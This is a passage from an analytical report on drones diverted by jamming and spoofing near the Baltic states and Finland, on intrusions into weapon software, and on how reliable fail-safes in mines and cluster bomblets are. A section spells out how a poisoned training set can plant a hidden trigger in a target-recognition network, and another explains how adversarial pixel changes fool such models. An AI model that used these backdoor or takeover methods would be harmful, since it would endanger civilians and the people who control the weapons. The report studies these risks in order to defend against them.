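The other 33 passed through the east of the country between 27 March and 27 November, most for only minutes. So five of the 39, or about 13%, are known to have come down over Estonia without being shot at. Most of the stray drones left with their engines still running, and the Estonian figures do not cover what, if anything, they hit afterwards.

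Herem compared the 39 entries with the "thousands" of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia over the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2% strayed into Estonian airspace. The risk per flight was low, but Ukraine was launching so many drones that Estonia still had an incursion about once a month.

The true figure is probably higher. Herem acknowledged that Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and nobody recorded the Aakre drone's arrival. Drones that fall in forests or at sea may never be counted. *Rajavartiolaitos* (2026), in the Finnish newspaper Kaleva, reports that in September a drone seen near Pellinki on the Finnish coast ran out of fuel and fell into the sea outside Finland's borders. The border guard thought it had probably come from Russia and that its operators had lost control. It left no trace on land, so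 it could have gone unrecorded if nobody had seen it.

A list made up mostly of wrecks and damaged buildings leaves out many harmless cases, so it will overstate how often a diverted drone does damage. Leaving out undiscovered warheads has the opposite effect on estimates of danger.

### Three explanations

Ukraine's government says Russia steers Ukrainian drones into NATO countries on purpose. On 31 March its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Ukraine had intelligence "confirming" deliberate Russian action in all the cases so far, according to *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says* (Myronyshena, 2026). He repeated the accusation after the Rēzekne incident, and Höller called that statement the strongest public confirmation of the tactic yet. But the statement came from the government whose drones had hit an ally, and neither report mentions flight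 data or intercepted orders that others could check.

Russia would have a motive to send drones astray. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former Latvian defence official, told The Times that stray drones let Moscow test NATO's air defences and political reactions very cheaply, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* says that Russian messaging then presents the incidents as proof that the Baltic states lend Ukraine their airspace. Russia might therefore welcome a stray drone whether or not it meant to send one. The think tank writes of drones "redirected or disrupted", which leaves open whether Russia sends them off course deliberately.

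A spoofing transmitter can push drones westward over a border by giving them a position too far east, and its operator need not know where they are going. Sending a drone to a particular chimney would be much harder, because its real position depends on its planned route as well as the false shift, and Ukrainian planners vary routes to suit the terrain and air defences. It is therefore quite plausible that drones were deliberately diverted towards Estonia, but much less plausible that they were aimed at the Auvere power station.

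The second explanation is that Russia is protecting its ports and the stray drones are a side effect. Major General Pekka Turunen, the head of Finnish military intelligence, took roughly this view in Daily Sabah's *Finland warns of rising risk of drones drifting from Ukraine war*. He said that Russia was countering attacks on its oil ports with GPS jamming, which could divert a drone. Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center had similarly said that the interference was meant to keep satellite-guided weapons from hitting their targets.

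The best evidence for this explanation is the Finnish investigation, which closed in September. The border guard concluded that "strong" GNSS jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland had combined with the weather to throw all four drones off course, according to a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. Antena 3 reports that investigators relied on technical examinations, tracking data and information from other countries, including Ukraine. The mention of weather fits jamming particularly well, since wind can carry away a drone that has lost its satellite position. The investigation's head at the border guard said that Finland had traced the route over the Gulf but could not know exactly where or how Ukraine had launched the drones. The finding that jamming caused the diversion also does not establish what the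 jammer's operators intended.

A third explanation is that some drones went astray because of planning mistakes or faults on board. Herem named human or technical error in a drone's settings as one possible cause, alongside Russian electronic and conventional air defence. Military Times reports that some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. Over that distance, an uncorrected heading error of three degrees is enough to take a drone 50 kilometres off target, which is more than the distance between Ust-Luga and Auvere. Other officials seem to have been thinking of route planning. Hanno Pevkur, Estonia's defence minister in May, said Ukraine should keep its trajectories as far from NATO territory as possible, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American radio station WOKV. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache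 for its NATO allies* (2026) reports that Pevkur's Polish counterpart asked Ukraine to be "more precise".

An error explains two flights better than jamming around the ports does. The drone that fell in Lithuania in March had crossed Belarus and came down after an attack on Primorsk, a port roughly 700 kilometres away. On 11 November at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, and one warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. One drone flew over Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, and Herem said nobody could give a substantiated reason. A transmitter elsewhere along either route could have been responsible, so these cases weaken the port explanation but do not prove an error.

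Russia says instead that the Baltic states deliberately opened their airspace to Ukraine, which all three deny. Herem argues that if Ukraine were using Estonia as a corridor, it would send far more than 39 drones out of thousands that way, though he concedes that the wreckage cannot prove which routes Ukraine planned.

The best-supported explanation for the Finnish drones is that they strayed as a side effect of jamming. The public evidence on the other drones is thinner, and a single flight could have had several causes. The low number of stray drones is evidence against a large Russian campaign to redirect them, but it does not rule out a small one, since a government that wanted to deny responsibility might divert only a few. In navigation records recovered from a wreck, a gap in the satellite positions would suggest jamming and a smooth track that disagrees with the inertial sensors would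 suggest spoofing, but neither would show what the transmitter's operators intended.

### Russian drones and a captured American one

Ukraine also diverts Russian drones, and this has apparently caused it the same problem. On the night of 15 September, NATO fighters shot down a Russian Gerbera drone over Lithuania. Lithuania's president said Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently knocked it off course (Meduza, *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course*, 2026). Ukraine had nothing obvious to gain from sending an enemy drone into a friendly country. If its defences can do this by accident, Russia's presumably can too, so the direction in which a drone strays is weak evidence of intent.

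The Gerbera is a cheap companion to the Shahed, the Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine also spoofs Shaheds, and its air force has often listed drones that vanished from radar separately from those it shot down. The number that vanished gives some indication of how many missions failed, but very little of how many warheads exploded or where. Not all Gerberas are empty decoys. In July 2025 Lithuania found one carrying about two kilograms of explosives at a military training ground about 100 kilometres inside NATO territory.

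An older case may have been a much more controlled diversion. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American stealth reconnaissance drone, an RQ-170 Sentinel, that looked largely intact. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's command link and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. A guided landing would explain the intact airframe, but so would the drone losing its link and gliding down by itself, so the case is poor evidence that spoofing can land an aircraft at a chosen spot.

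Captured drones are a worry in the Baltic region too. UNIAN's account of the Times article says Poland and Lithuania have warned that Russia could stockpile captured Ukrainian drones for a staged attack on a NATO country, but it gives no evidence that Russia has done so. If Russia staged such an attack, neighbouring countries would have to distinguish a stray Ukrainian drone from one under Russian control, and the wreckage might look identical.

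### When the weapon chooses its own target

As far as anyone has shown, the drones in these incidents were mostly flying to stored coordinates. A weapon that searches for targets would be more dangerous off course, because it could find and attack a target in the area it strayed into.

Spoofing also undermines one of the main protections, a limit on the area in which the weapon may attack. Suppose the software allows the loitering munition from the earlier example to attack radars only inside a square 20 kilometres on each side. If false signals shift its calculated position by 30 kilometres, the software will still enforce the limit, but around a square of the same size that lies entirely outside the permitted one. A limit on flight time is less vulnerable, provided that the timer runs on the weapon's own clock, since spoofed satellite signals can also carry a false time.

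A diverted drone may also recover in flight. On 1 September a drone flew towards the Estonian border city of Narva, then turned back to Russia without crossing the border, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. It may have flown out of the interference and regained its true position, or the turn may have been part of its planned route. A drone that recovers in this way resumes its original attack with its warhead still live, so people at the original target are in danger again.

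## Compromised software, altered AI models and hostile takeover

A drone may recover from spoofing once it flies out of the transmitter's range, but an intruder's changes to its software stay with it and may survive a restart. Altered software can also do things that jamming cannot, such as replace the target list or stay inactive for a year before acting.

### Where an intruder can get in

An intruder can interfere with a weapon's software at the suppliers that write much of it, on the server that distributes new versions, at the control station where crews load missions, or on the onboard computer that runs the programs. These programs often include an AI model that recognises targets.

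Much of the technology behind autonomy comes from civilian companies. Vignard warns of the risk when armed forces have to retrofit military-grade security onto civilian components. A supplier's code may contain an accidental weakness or a backdoor, a hidden way in that somebody added on purpose. Either flaw would already be in the weapon on delivery, so the owner would have no clean version to compare it with.

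Updates give attackers another opening. Andreas Hellander, in *Britain is racing to build killer drones*, argues that autonomous drones work best with constantly updated information, and that sending it through somebody else's server gives hackers a chance to intercept it. His company sells a method of training AI models that keeps the data on each device, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He is probably right about the server, but devices that train a shared model still have to send something to each other, and a captured drone could send a false contribution.

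Testers and hackers have taken control of both control stations and onboard computers. Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?* reports that American security testers took over computer terminals and saw what the operators were seeing in real time. The clearest example of an intrusion into a moving vehicle's computer is in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), which describes two hackers who revealed in 2015 that they could remotely take control of the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road.

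| Entry point | What an attack may stop | What keeps working | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Whatever depends on the faulty part | The rest of the weapon, and often the faulty part too until someone exploits it | Probably not in advance, since every new weapon behaves the same way |
| Update server | Weapons that install the bad version | Weapons that have not updated yet | Quickly if weapons stop working, slowly if only their behaviour changes |
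| Control station | Orders and reports | Weapons already in the air | Yes if the screens go dead, perhaps not if the intruder only changes orders |
| Onboard computer | Navigation, engine control or targeting | The explosive and any purely mechanical part of the fuze | Yes if the weapon crashes, perhaps not if its reports are false |
| AI model | Correct recognition of targets | Flight, navigation, command link and fuze | Often only after a wrong attack |

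An owner learns about a weapon in flight mostly from the weapon's own status reports, which an intruder in the onboard computer can falsify. Strange behaviour is also a poor warning sign of an intrusion. Vignard points out that operators get used to AI systems doing surprising things, because finding unexpected solutions is part of what makes them useful. Her example is a good move that the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which experts called "non-human". An operator who has seen a drone take several odd but sensible routes may not worry about the next one, even if an intruder has chosen it.

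### Stopping, misdirecting and waiting

An intruder can disable a weapon by corrupting its software so that it won't start or can't fly. The owner usually notices soon and can look for the cause. If the weapon is already in the air, it comes down, possibly with its warhead still live, as it might after any other failure.

An intruder who wants a weapon to destroy the wrong target needs its engine, navigation and fuze to work, and so has a good reason to leave them alone. A fail-safe that checks for faults may then find none. The owner may not learn of the intrusion until the weapon explodes, and even then the strike could look like a mistake by the crew.

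The third aim is to leave code that does nothing until a condition is met, such as a certain date, position, radio message or shape in front of the camera. Attackers have a strong incentive to wait. Vignard notes that an unknown flaw is worthless once somebody announces, discovers or uses it. A state with a way into an enemy's drones may therefore save it for a war, when disabling or redirecting them would matter most.

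Dormant malicious code can make a weapon dangerous for as long as the weapon exists. The weapon passes its inspections, so the owner stores it, transports it, lets people work beside it and eventually launches it. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the code. If the code is triggered by a condition that occurs on one flight in 100,000, a programme of 1,000 test flights has about a 1% chance of triggering it. If the trigger is a radio message known only to the intruder, no number of ordinary flights will reveal the code.

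The person who planted the code may also lose control of it. If the code is set to activate at a certain position, a training flight could trigger it years after the dispute that led to the attack has ended. Other people can also find and use the same way in. Vignard gives the example of EternalBlue, an exploit that a government agency had developed and kept. Hackers stole it and put it online, and in 2017 it became part of WannaCry, a program used to lock people's files and demand money. A government that plants dormant code in another state's weapons is taking a similar risk with systems that carry explosives.

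Finding the code in one weapon does not show whether the others have it. To use the weapons again, their owner has to replace the software with a version it can trust, which is difficult if nobody knows when the intrusion began.

### Changing the orders instead of flying the machine

Scharre argued in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* that autonomy makes a successful intrusion much worse. In his comparison, a cyber attack might ground a modern fighter, but an intruder would struggle to take control of it with a pilot in the cockpit. A remotely piloted drone has no pilot on board, but the intruder has to reproduce the controls to operate it. With an autonomous weapon, the intruder only has to change the higher-level instructions, and the weapon carries them out.

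For the loitering munition in the earlier example, these instructions might be a search area and a list of radar types. An intruder who edits the list needs no video feed, flying skill or continuous connection. After a few seconds of access, the munition's own software would search for and attack the radar types on the edited list, even if its owner jammed every frequency the intruder could use.

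Part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Many remotely piloted drones already fly between stored positions on autopilot, so an intruder could also redirect one by editing a position. The 2015 car hackers did not need high-level instructions either, since they controlled the brakes and steering directly, although crashing a car is much easier than flying a drone to a chosen building and hitting it. Autonomy mainly makes a difference in targeting, because an intruder can let the weapon find, select and aim at a target.

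The hardware also limits the intruder. A munition that can only sense radar emissions will not attack an ordinary bus, whatever its target list contains, but it could attack the radar at a civilian airport or one belonging to its owner's side. It cannot fly further than its fuel allows, and if it has no receiver, the intruder must compromise it before launch. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July seems to have had no receiver.

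The damage that faulty targeting software can do depends on the type of weapon, as Scharre shows by comparing anti-radar weapons. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours but can destroy only one wrong target. A reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles could go on attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. The comparison applies equally to software that an intruder has altered.

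People provide some protection against false orders. Scharre observes that a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly troops will probably ignore it, and a crew can reject target coordinates that turn out to be its own base. A machine does neither unless someone has programmed it to. Scharre argues that enemies would therefore have strong incentives to hack autonomous weapons and turn them on their owners.

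This protection is unreliable, though. In 2003, human-operated American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. An Army investigation criticised the crews' culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews who accept a computer's accidental misidentification may well accept one planted by an intruder. The Patriot crews did stop the batteries soon after each mistake, however, and Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version could have shot down many more aircraft.

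Scharre wrote at a time when autonomous weapons, he said, "generally do not exist", so his argument was a prediction. It is most convincing for reusable armed drones that accept new missions by radio. An intruder can cause at most one explosion in the wrong place with a one-way munition that has no receiver, but could do far more harm by reaching a thousand of them through the same update server.

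### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Scharre shares Vignard's worry about flaws common to every weapon of a type. Such a flaw raises the risk of losing a whole fleet at once, even if the average loss stays the same. If each drone in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1% chance of falling under an intruder's control, the owner loses 10 drones on average, whether the drones' weaknesses are independent or shared. If the weaknesses are independent, the owner would almost never lose more than 25 drones. If all the drones share one flaw, there is a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 1,000.

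For this reason Scharre asks militaries to consider the damage that all the autonomous weapons of one type could do if they failed together. People, by contrast, make mistakes in different ways, he argues, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same error at the same moment. The Patriot crews' shared training and habit of believing the computer suggest that this is only partly true.

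Weapons that share a flaw will not necessarily all be compromised. An attacker who has to plug a cable into each drone will reach few of them. Some weapons will be switched off or running an older version of the software, and the first strange crash may alert the owner. The danger to the whole fleet is greatest when one action can affect many weapons, as with an attack on the supplier or the update server. Giving each drone its own cryptographic keys helps if an intruder has stolen the keys to one, but not if the flaw is in the software that checks the keys.

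Using several different programs would reduce the number of weapons that one flaw can affect. However, Vignard writes that different systems may interact in ways that nobody foresaw, even attacking their own side, and that testing all the combinations is slow and expensive. Common standards make weapons easier to use together but make a shared flaw more likely. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the message formats the same and vary the parts that protect against the worst outcomes, such as the circuit that blocks the fuze.

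One incident can also take a whole fleet out of use. Vignard expects that, after an apparent takeover, an owner might ground an entire class of weapons while investigators work out whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an enemy. Grounding protects people from weapons still in storage, but not from those already in the air or on the seabed.

### Months without contact

Vignard also argues that the longer a weapon stays deployed, particularly out of contact, the more time an enemy has to find and exploit a flaw in it. Its operators, being further from it, may also take longer to notice a problem. She cites an estimate from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that software flaws last 10 months on average before someone finds and fixes them.

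How much this matters depends on the length of the mission. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an enemy finds usable flaws at random times, on average one every 10 months. The chance of finding at least one is less than 0.1% during a six-hour flight and about 45% during a six-month deployment. The argument is therefore weak for a loitering munition, which an intruder would almost certainly attack with a flaw found before launch, but it is a serious objection to underwater vehicles and other weapons that wait for months.

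Being out of contact partly protects a weapon, because an enemy who finds a flaw still needs a route to the weapon. If its receiver is off, the remaining route is through its sensors. The software has to process whatever the camera, radar or microphone picks up, and an enemy can control some of that. A receiver left on for repairs or abort orders gives the enemy another route.

### Hidden triggers and altered inputs

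An AI model that recognises targets learns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers write. The model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple calculations. Developers give it thousands of labelled pictures, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its answers match the labels. An attacker can corrupt this training or change the images the model later receives.

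A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, usually comes from tampered training data. It could work like this:

1. The attacker adds pictures of tanks with a small yellow square on them to the training set, and labels them "truck".
2. The network learns to recognise tanks in general, because most of the pictures still have correct labels.
3. It also learns that a yellow square means "truck", because this reduces its errors on the altered pictures.
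4. The developers test it on ordinary pictures, which contain no yellow squares, and it performs normally.
5. In the field, the enemy paints yellow squares on its tanks.

This protects the enemy's tanks. If a mark instead made an ambulance look like a tank, the weapon could kill people who have nothing to do with the attack, and a similar mark might appear on some vehicles by chance. A programmer could not find either trigger by reading the code, because the rule is spread across a very large number of weights and no line of code mentions a yellow square.

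Altered inputs don't require any access to the weapon. A simplified model shows why small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the software multiplies the brightness *x* of each pixel by a weight *w* and adds up the results, and calls the object a tank if the total is above zero. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount *ε*, always in the direction that raises the total, changes it by

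*ε* × Σ|*w*|

If the picture has 10,000 pixels, the weights have an average size of 0.02 and each pixel changes by 0.01, the total rises by 2. This turns a fairly clear "no" at −1 into an equally clear "yes" at +1, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly when the changes are small.

Scharre describes a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on neural networks that could generally identify objects about as well as people can. The networks identified animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence in some pictures that looked like static or wavy lines to people. A high confidence score is therefore poor evidence that a weapon has found a real target.

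That experiment used images on a computer, where the researchers could control every pixel. A pattern that works on a screen may fail on a battlefield, where objects appear at changing distances and angles, in different light and partly behind other things. Vignard's main example, a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign, is also an illustration of the method. Neither shows how often the method would work against a weapon in flight. The 2015 car hack involved real vehicles, but it exploited flaws in ordinary software rather than in image recognition.

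An enemy can improve its chances by practising on a copy of the model, which it might recover from a one-way drone that failed to explode. If the drone's computer module is unencrypted, like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone, the enemy could try thousands of patterns against the software without flying anything, then test the best ones outdoors.

Checking the model before deployment is harder than checking a conventional program. In 2017 Vignard wrote that there was no way to verify that a system based on neural networks would perform as requested. Testing gives some assurance about the kinds of image it covers, but a trigger outside them can escape detection. Models that continue to learn after deployment are even harder to check, because the version in the field is no longer the one that the developers tested.

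A more practical defence is to limit the effect of a wrong answer. A weapon might require two different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, to agree, so that paint alone cannot make it identify something as a target. This only helps if an intruder cannot alter the models for both sensors through the same server.

### What American weapon tests have found

The best public evidence about weapon software comes from American tests, although these cover weapons in general and rarely name the ones that failed. Vignard reports that the Pentagon's head of operational testing concluded from a 2014 review that nearly all the systems tested were significantly vulnerable to cyber attack.

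Four years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the US Congress's investigative office, found that testers playing the enemy had taken control of weapon systems relatively easily and operated largely undetected. Federal Times reports that one two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. According to HSToday, a security news site, the causes included weak password management and unencrypted communications, which are both basic mistakes.

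Programme officials told the auditors that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. Some may have been, because a test team can start on a network that a real enemy would first have to reach. But the tests also left out some of the threats that systems would face in a war, and some programmes had not been tested at all, so GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably only a fraction of the total.

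Testing then increased, but GAO (2021) found that some weapon contracts contained no cyber security requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and that officials added vague ones later. A contractor only has to deliver what is in the contract. Current policy requires cyber testing during the development of every defence system, including early prototypes, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*.

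The newest results are in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office. The office was able to assess the survivability of 12 systems. It judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, and blamed the failures mainly on cyber weaknesses. In the previous nine years, it rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable.

The rise from 30% to 50% is weak evidence of progress. With 12 systems, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and DOT&E does not pick systems at random. "Survivable" also covers missiles and other physical threats, so the figure does not measure cyber security alone. DOT&E also reports that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers. It recommends checking the "software factories" where contractors build and update programs, as well as their supply chains. A test of the finished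 weapon can easily miss an intrusion there.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff cuts since May 2025 have reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Employees told the auditors that they now had more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The watchdog POGO also found that DOT&E had removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which limits what the public can see. If the number of reported weaknesses falls over the next few years, the reason could be that fewer people are looking for them.

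The Pentagon also wants to limit what intruders can do once they are inside. Slides by its chief information officer, DoW CIO (2025), describe extending "zero trust" to weapon systems. Under zero trust, a computer checks every request for data, even one from its own network. This would have hindered the test team that took over a weapon in a day. It offers much less protection if the intruder has altered the program that does the checking or stolen an authorised user's identity.

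These audits show that determined testers can break into many American weapons, but not how many of those weapons could be turned against their owners. An intruder who takes over an operator's terminal may still be far from controlling the fuze.

### Mathematical proof and automated search

Testing can cover only a small fraction of the situations a program might face. A program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500,000 years. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to show that the program follows its specification for every possible input. DARPA pursued this approach for drones and other military vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme.

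The approach is most useful for the small core of software that keeps the other programs separate. If a proof shows that the camera's software cannot write to the flight controls, an intruder who breaks into the camera cannot get from there to the flight controls. The owner does not have to prove anything about the camera's software, which may be far too large to verify.

A proof that a drone's software meets its specification does not solve several of the problems in this section. It covers only what the specification contains, so a verified drone can still obey a false order authenticated with a stolen key. It also assumes that the hardware works as its designers describe. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a tank looks like, so the drone's AI model can still contain a hidden trigger. Verification would therefore help a great deal against someone trying to take over the drone's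 flight controls, but less against someone who can change its orders through an authorised channel.

Automated searches for software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Vignard describes a 2016 DARPA contest in which machines had to repair flaws in their own code within seconds, a task that usually took people months, while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' code. The team behind the winner, Mayhem, later received a contract to find flaws in American military software. AI systems have since become much more capable, and by 2026 this kind of search needs far less expert labour than it did in 2016.

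The owner has the source code, can search it for flaws before launch, and can repair what it finds, while an enemy may have to work from a captured drone. New software that has been through many automated searches should contain fewer easy flaws than the systems GAO described in 2018.

Weapons already deployed benefit least. If faster searching cuts the average time for an enemy to find a usable flaw from 10 months to one, the chance that the enemy finds one during a six-month deployment rises from about 45% to more than 99%. For a six-hour flight, it rises only from 0.08% to 0.8%. Repairs can even increase the risk to weapons that cannot receive them, because an enemy can often work out what the owner has fixed by comparing the old software with the new, and the old version may still be running in a weapon on the seabed.

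## Fail-safe mechanisms and how reliable they are

An owner who cannot repair a compromised weapon in the air or on the seabed has to rely on its fail-safes. A weapon may have several, which act at different times, from before launch to months after it stops moving. Most of the public data on how often fail-safes work comes from landmines and cluster bomblets, because armies have used these in large numbers and clearance teams have counted those left behind.

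### Six mechanisms

The safe-and-arm device acts first. In a typical fuze, it holds a sensitive detonator out of line with the main explosive, so a knock or spark cannot set off the warhead. When the device senses the conditions of a real launch, such as strong acceleration or rapid spin, a slide or rotor moves the detonator into line. American scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over an area, need two signals at launch to arm, one usually physical and the other electronic. This requirement is in an Army manual quoted in *Military Operations* (2002), GAO's audit of mine use in the 1991 Gulf War. A mechanical device needs neither the main computer nor the command link, so an intruder cannot arm a weapon in its crate just by changing the software.

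Once the weapon is active, time and area limits should stop it from attacking after a set period or outside a set zone. Both usually run on the main computer, which an intruder may control, and an area limit also depends on navigation data. Even when a limit works, the weapon may still be flying with a live warhead, so it needs another mechanism to deal with the explosive.

Commanded destruction relies on the owner sending an order that sets off the warhead or a separate charge, so it doesn't work if the link is dead. It usually leaves fragments, and sometimes lumps of explosive if the warhead breaks up without detonating.

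The three remaining mechanisms work without a command. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a United Nations treaty on landmines and booby traps, defines them. *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a United States paper on anti-vehicle mines for talks in Geneva, compares them to household objects.

A self-destruct mechanism detonates the munition when a timer runs out. The timer can have its own battery and circuit. After the detonation, a clearance team only has to check that nothing is left. If the mechanism fails, the munition is as dangerous as before.

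Self-neutralisation disables a mine's fuze or another part at a set time, without an explosion. The owner can later fit a new fuze and use the mine again, but the explosive is still there, so clearance teams may have to treat the mine as live.

A munition self-deactivates when a part it needs, usually the battery, runs out for good. According to the American paper, this is the most reliable method because no mechanism has to act. A mine stays lethal if its self-destruct timer breaks, but it becomes safe sooner if its battery dies early.

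Self-deactivation is slower than a timer, because the battery has to run out, and it leaves the explosive in place. It also helps only if the fuze needs electricity, so it doesn't disable purely mechanical fuzes. The treaty requires the exhaustion to be irreversible, which rules out a drone's rechargeable battery, because whoever finds the drone can recharge it.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Does it need the main computer or the link? | What it leaves |
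|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-and-arm device | Stays closed until it senses a launch | No, if it is mechanical | A complete, unarmed warhead |
| Time or area limit | Clock or calculated position | Usually the computer | An armed weapon that should have stopped attacking |
| Commanded destruction | Order from the owner | The link, and often the computer | Fragments, sometimes loose explosive |
| Self-destruction | Timer | No, if the timer is separate | Fragments |
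| Self-neutralisation | Timer | No, if the timer is separate | Intact explosive with a disabled fuze |
| Self-deactivation | Battery or another part runs out | No, but software can change how fast a battery drains | Intact explosive with a fuze that cannot work |

### What the mine standard allows

The protocol requires anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or rockets to be designed and built so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. These limits are a useful benchmark for other weapons, although the protocol does not apply to anti-ship mines and its definition of a mine does not include loitering munitions.

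Suppose an army scatters 10,000 weapons that just meet this standard, and all of them activate. After 30 days, at most 1,000 have failed to self-destruct. After 120 days, at most 10 still work. If self-destruction fails in the full 1,000, the back-up has to disable 990 of them. All 1,000 still contain explosive, and a clearance team cannot tell from the outside which 10 are live.

The standard still leaves far less danger than ordinary mines do. The American paper proposes measuring danger in mine-years, the number of working mines multiplied by the years they work. If 10,000 ordinary mines last 30 years each, they produce 300,000 mine-years. The treaty standard allows about 1,400, even if the last 10 mines also work for 30 years. The reduction is more than 99%, close to the paper's figure of 99.6%.

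However, the word "activated" leaves out a mine that breaks on landing and never arms, although it still contains explosive. The limits also apply to the design, not to what people find after a war, and they cover ordinary failures rather than tampering. If the 10,000 weapons were drones whose self-destruct timers ran on shared software, an intruder who changed that software could leave far more than 1,000 intact.

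### Claims, tests and battlefields

The United States reported that it had tested 35,093 anti-personnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines under a full range of conditions, and that none was still live after 15 days. With no failures among 66,258 mines, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate under those conditions is below about one in 22,000. This is good evidence for the 99.99% self-destruct reliability that the Pentagon claimed to GAO, but it is not enough to establish the 99.9999% in the American paper, because confirming a rate of one failure in a million would need a test about 45 times larger.

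American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. GAO calculated that about 12 should have remained at the claimed failure rate, but Conventional Munitions Systems, a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977.

The Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable. Its best example was that the contractor had reported 746 unexploded RAAM mines, although American forces had fired only 432. The discrepancy is serious, but excluding every RAAM mine still leaves 1,231 unexploded mines, about 100 times what GAO expected from the whole war. A Pentagon official who visited the clearance operation also thought its record-keeping was thorough and accurate.

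The American paper has a better defence. According to the paper, clearance teams did find about 1% of the mines, but these had broken and never activated, and no mine worked after its self-destruct time. That could be true of most of them. The contractor's staff still treated the mines as hazardous, and some thought they had seen Gator mines, an air-dropped type, explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, which they suspected was due to the desert heat. The official figures are not entirely reliable either. American forces used 165,030 of these mines according to the paper, about 47,000 more than the Pentagon reported to GAO in the same year.

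The paper adds that, even in an improbable worst case, the mines did ten times better than the treaty requires. This is right for self-destruction, since the 1% that failed is a tenth of the 10% limit. But if all of those failed mines had still worked after 120 days, they would have been ten times the limit of one in 1,000. Whether the mines met that second limit therefore depends on how many still worked, which a count of wreckage cannot show.

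Other American documents give higher failure rates than the Pentagon claims. According to the Army manual, 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, although only one of the failures that GAO describes was a hazardous dud. An Army study in 2000 found dud rates of over 7% for RAAM mines with short timers and over 10% for those with long timers.

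Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) accepts that self-destructing mines may be safer than mines that last for decades, but argues that they are still not safe and take just as long to clear. It adds that they could in some ways endanger civilians more than ordinary mines, because they are used randomly and in large numbers. The argument is relevant again because a Pentagon memo of 2 December 2025 allows commanders to use anti-personnel mines anywhere in the world, according to an issue brief from the American Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2021, since updated).

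### Bomblets in Lebanon

The M85, an Israeli cluster bomblet, is the best-documented case of a self-destruct mechanism failing more often in war than its makers claimed. One artillery shell carries 49 of these bomblets. If a bomblet's impact fuze fails, a delay mechanism should detonate it. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1% remained unexploded, and British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%.

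King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined places in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired the bomblets in 2006. At the three sites where the evidence was good enough to calculate a failure rate, the rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. The researchers chose from sites where someone had already found unexploded bomblets, which biases the results upwards. But they left out shells that had failed to open properly, and the ground was mostly hard, which helps impact fuzes work. The rate for all the M85s in Lebanon is therefore uncertain, but a rate below 1% is very hard to reconcile with these results.

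How the bomblets failed matters more for autonomous weapons than the exact percentage that failed. Some were crushed as they left the shell, broken by excessive spin, or hit by fragments from a neighbouring explosion. If the damage happened before the arming slide moved, neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct mechanism could set off the charge, because these apparently separate protections both depended on the slide.

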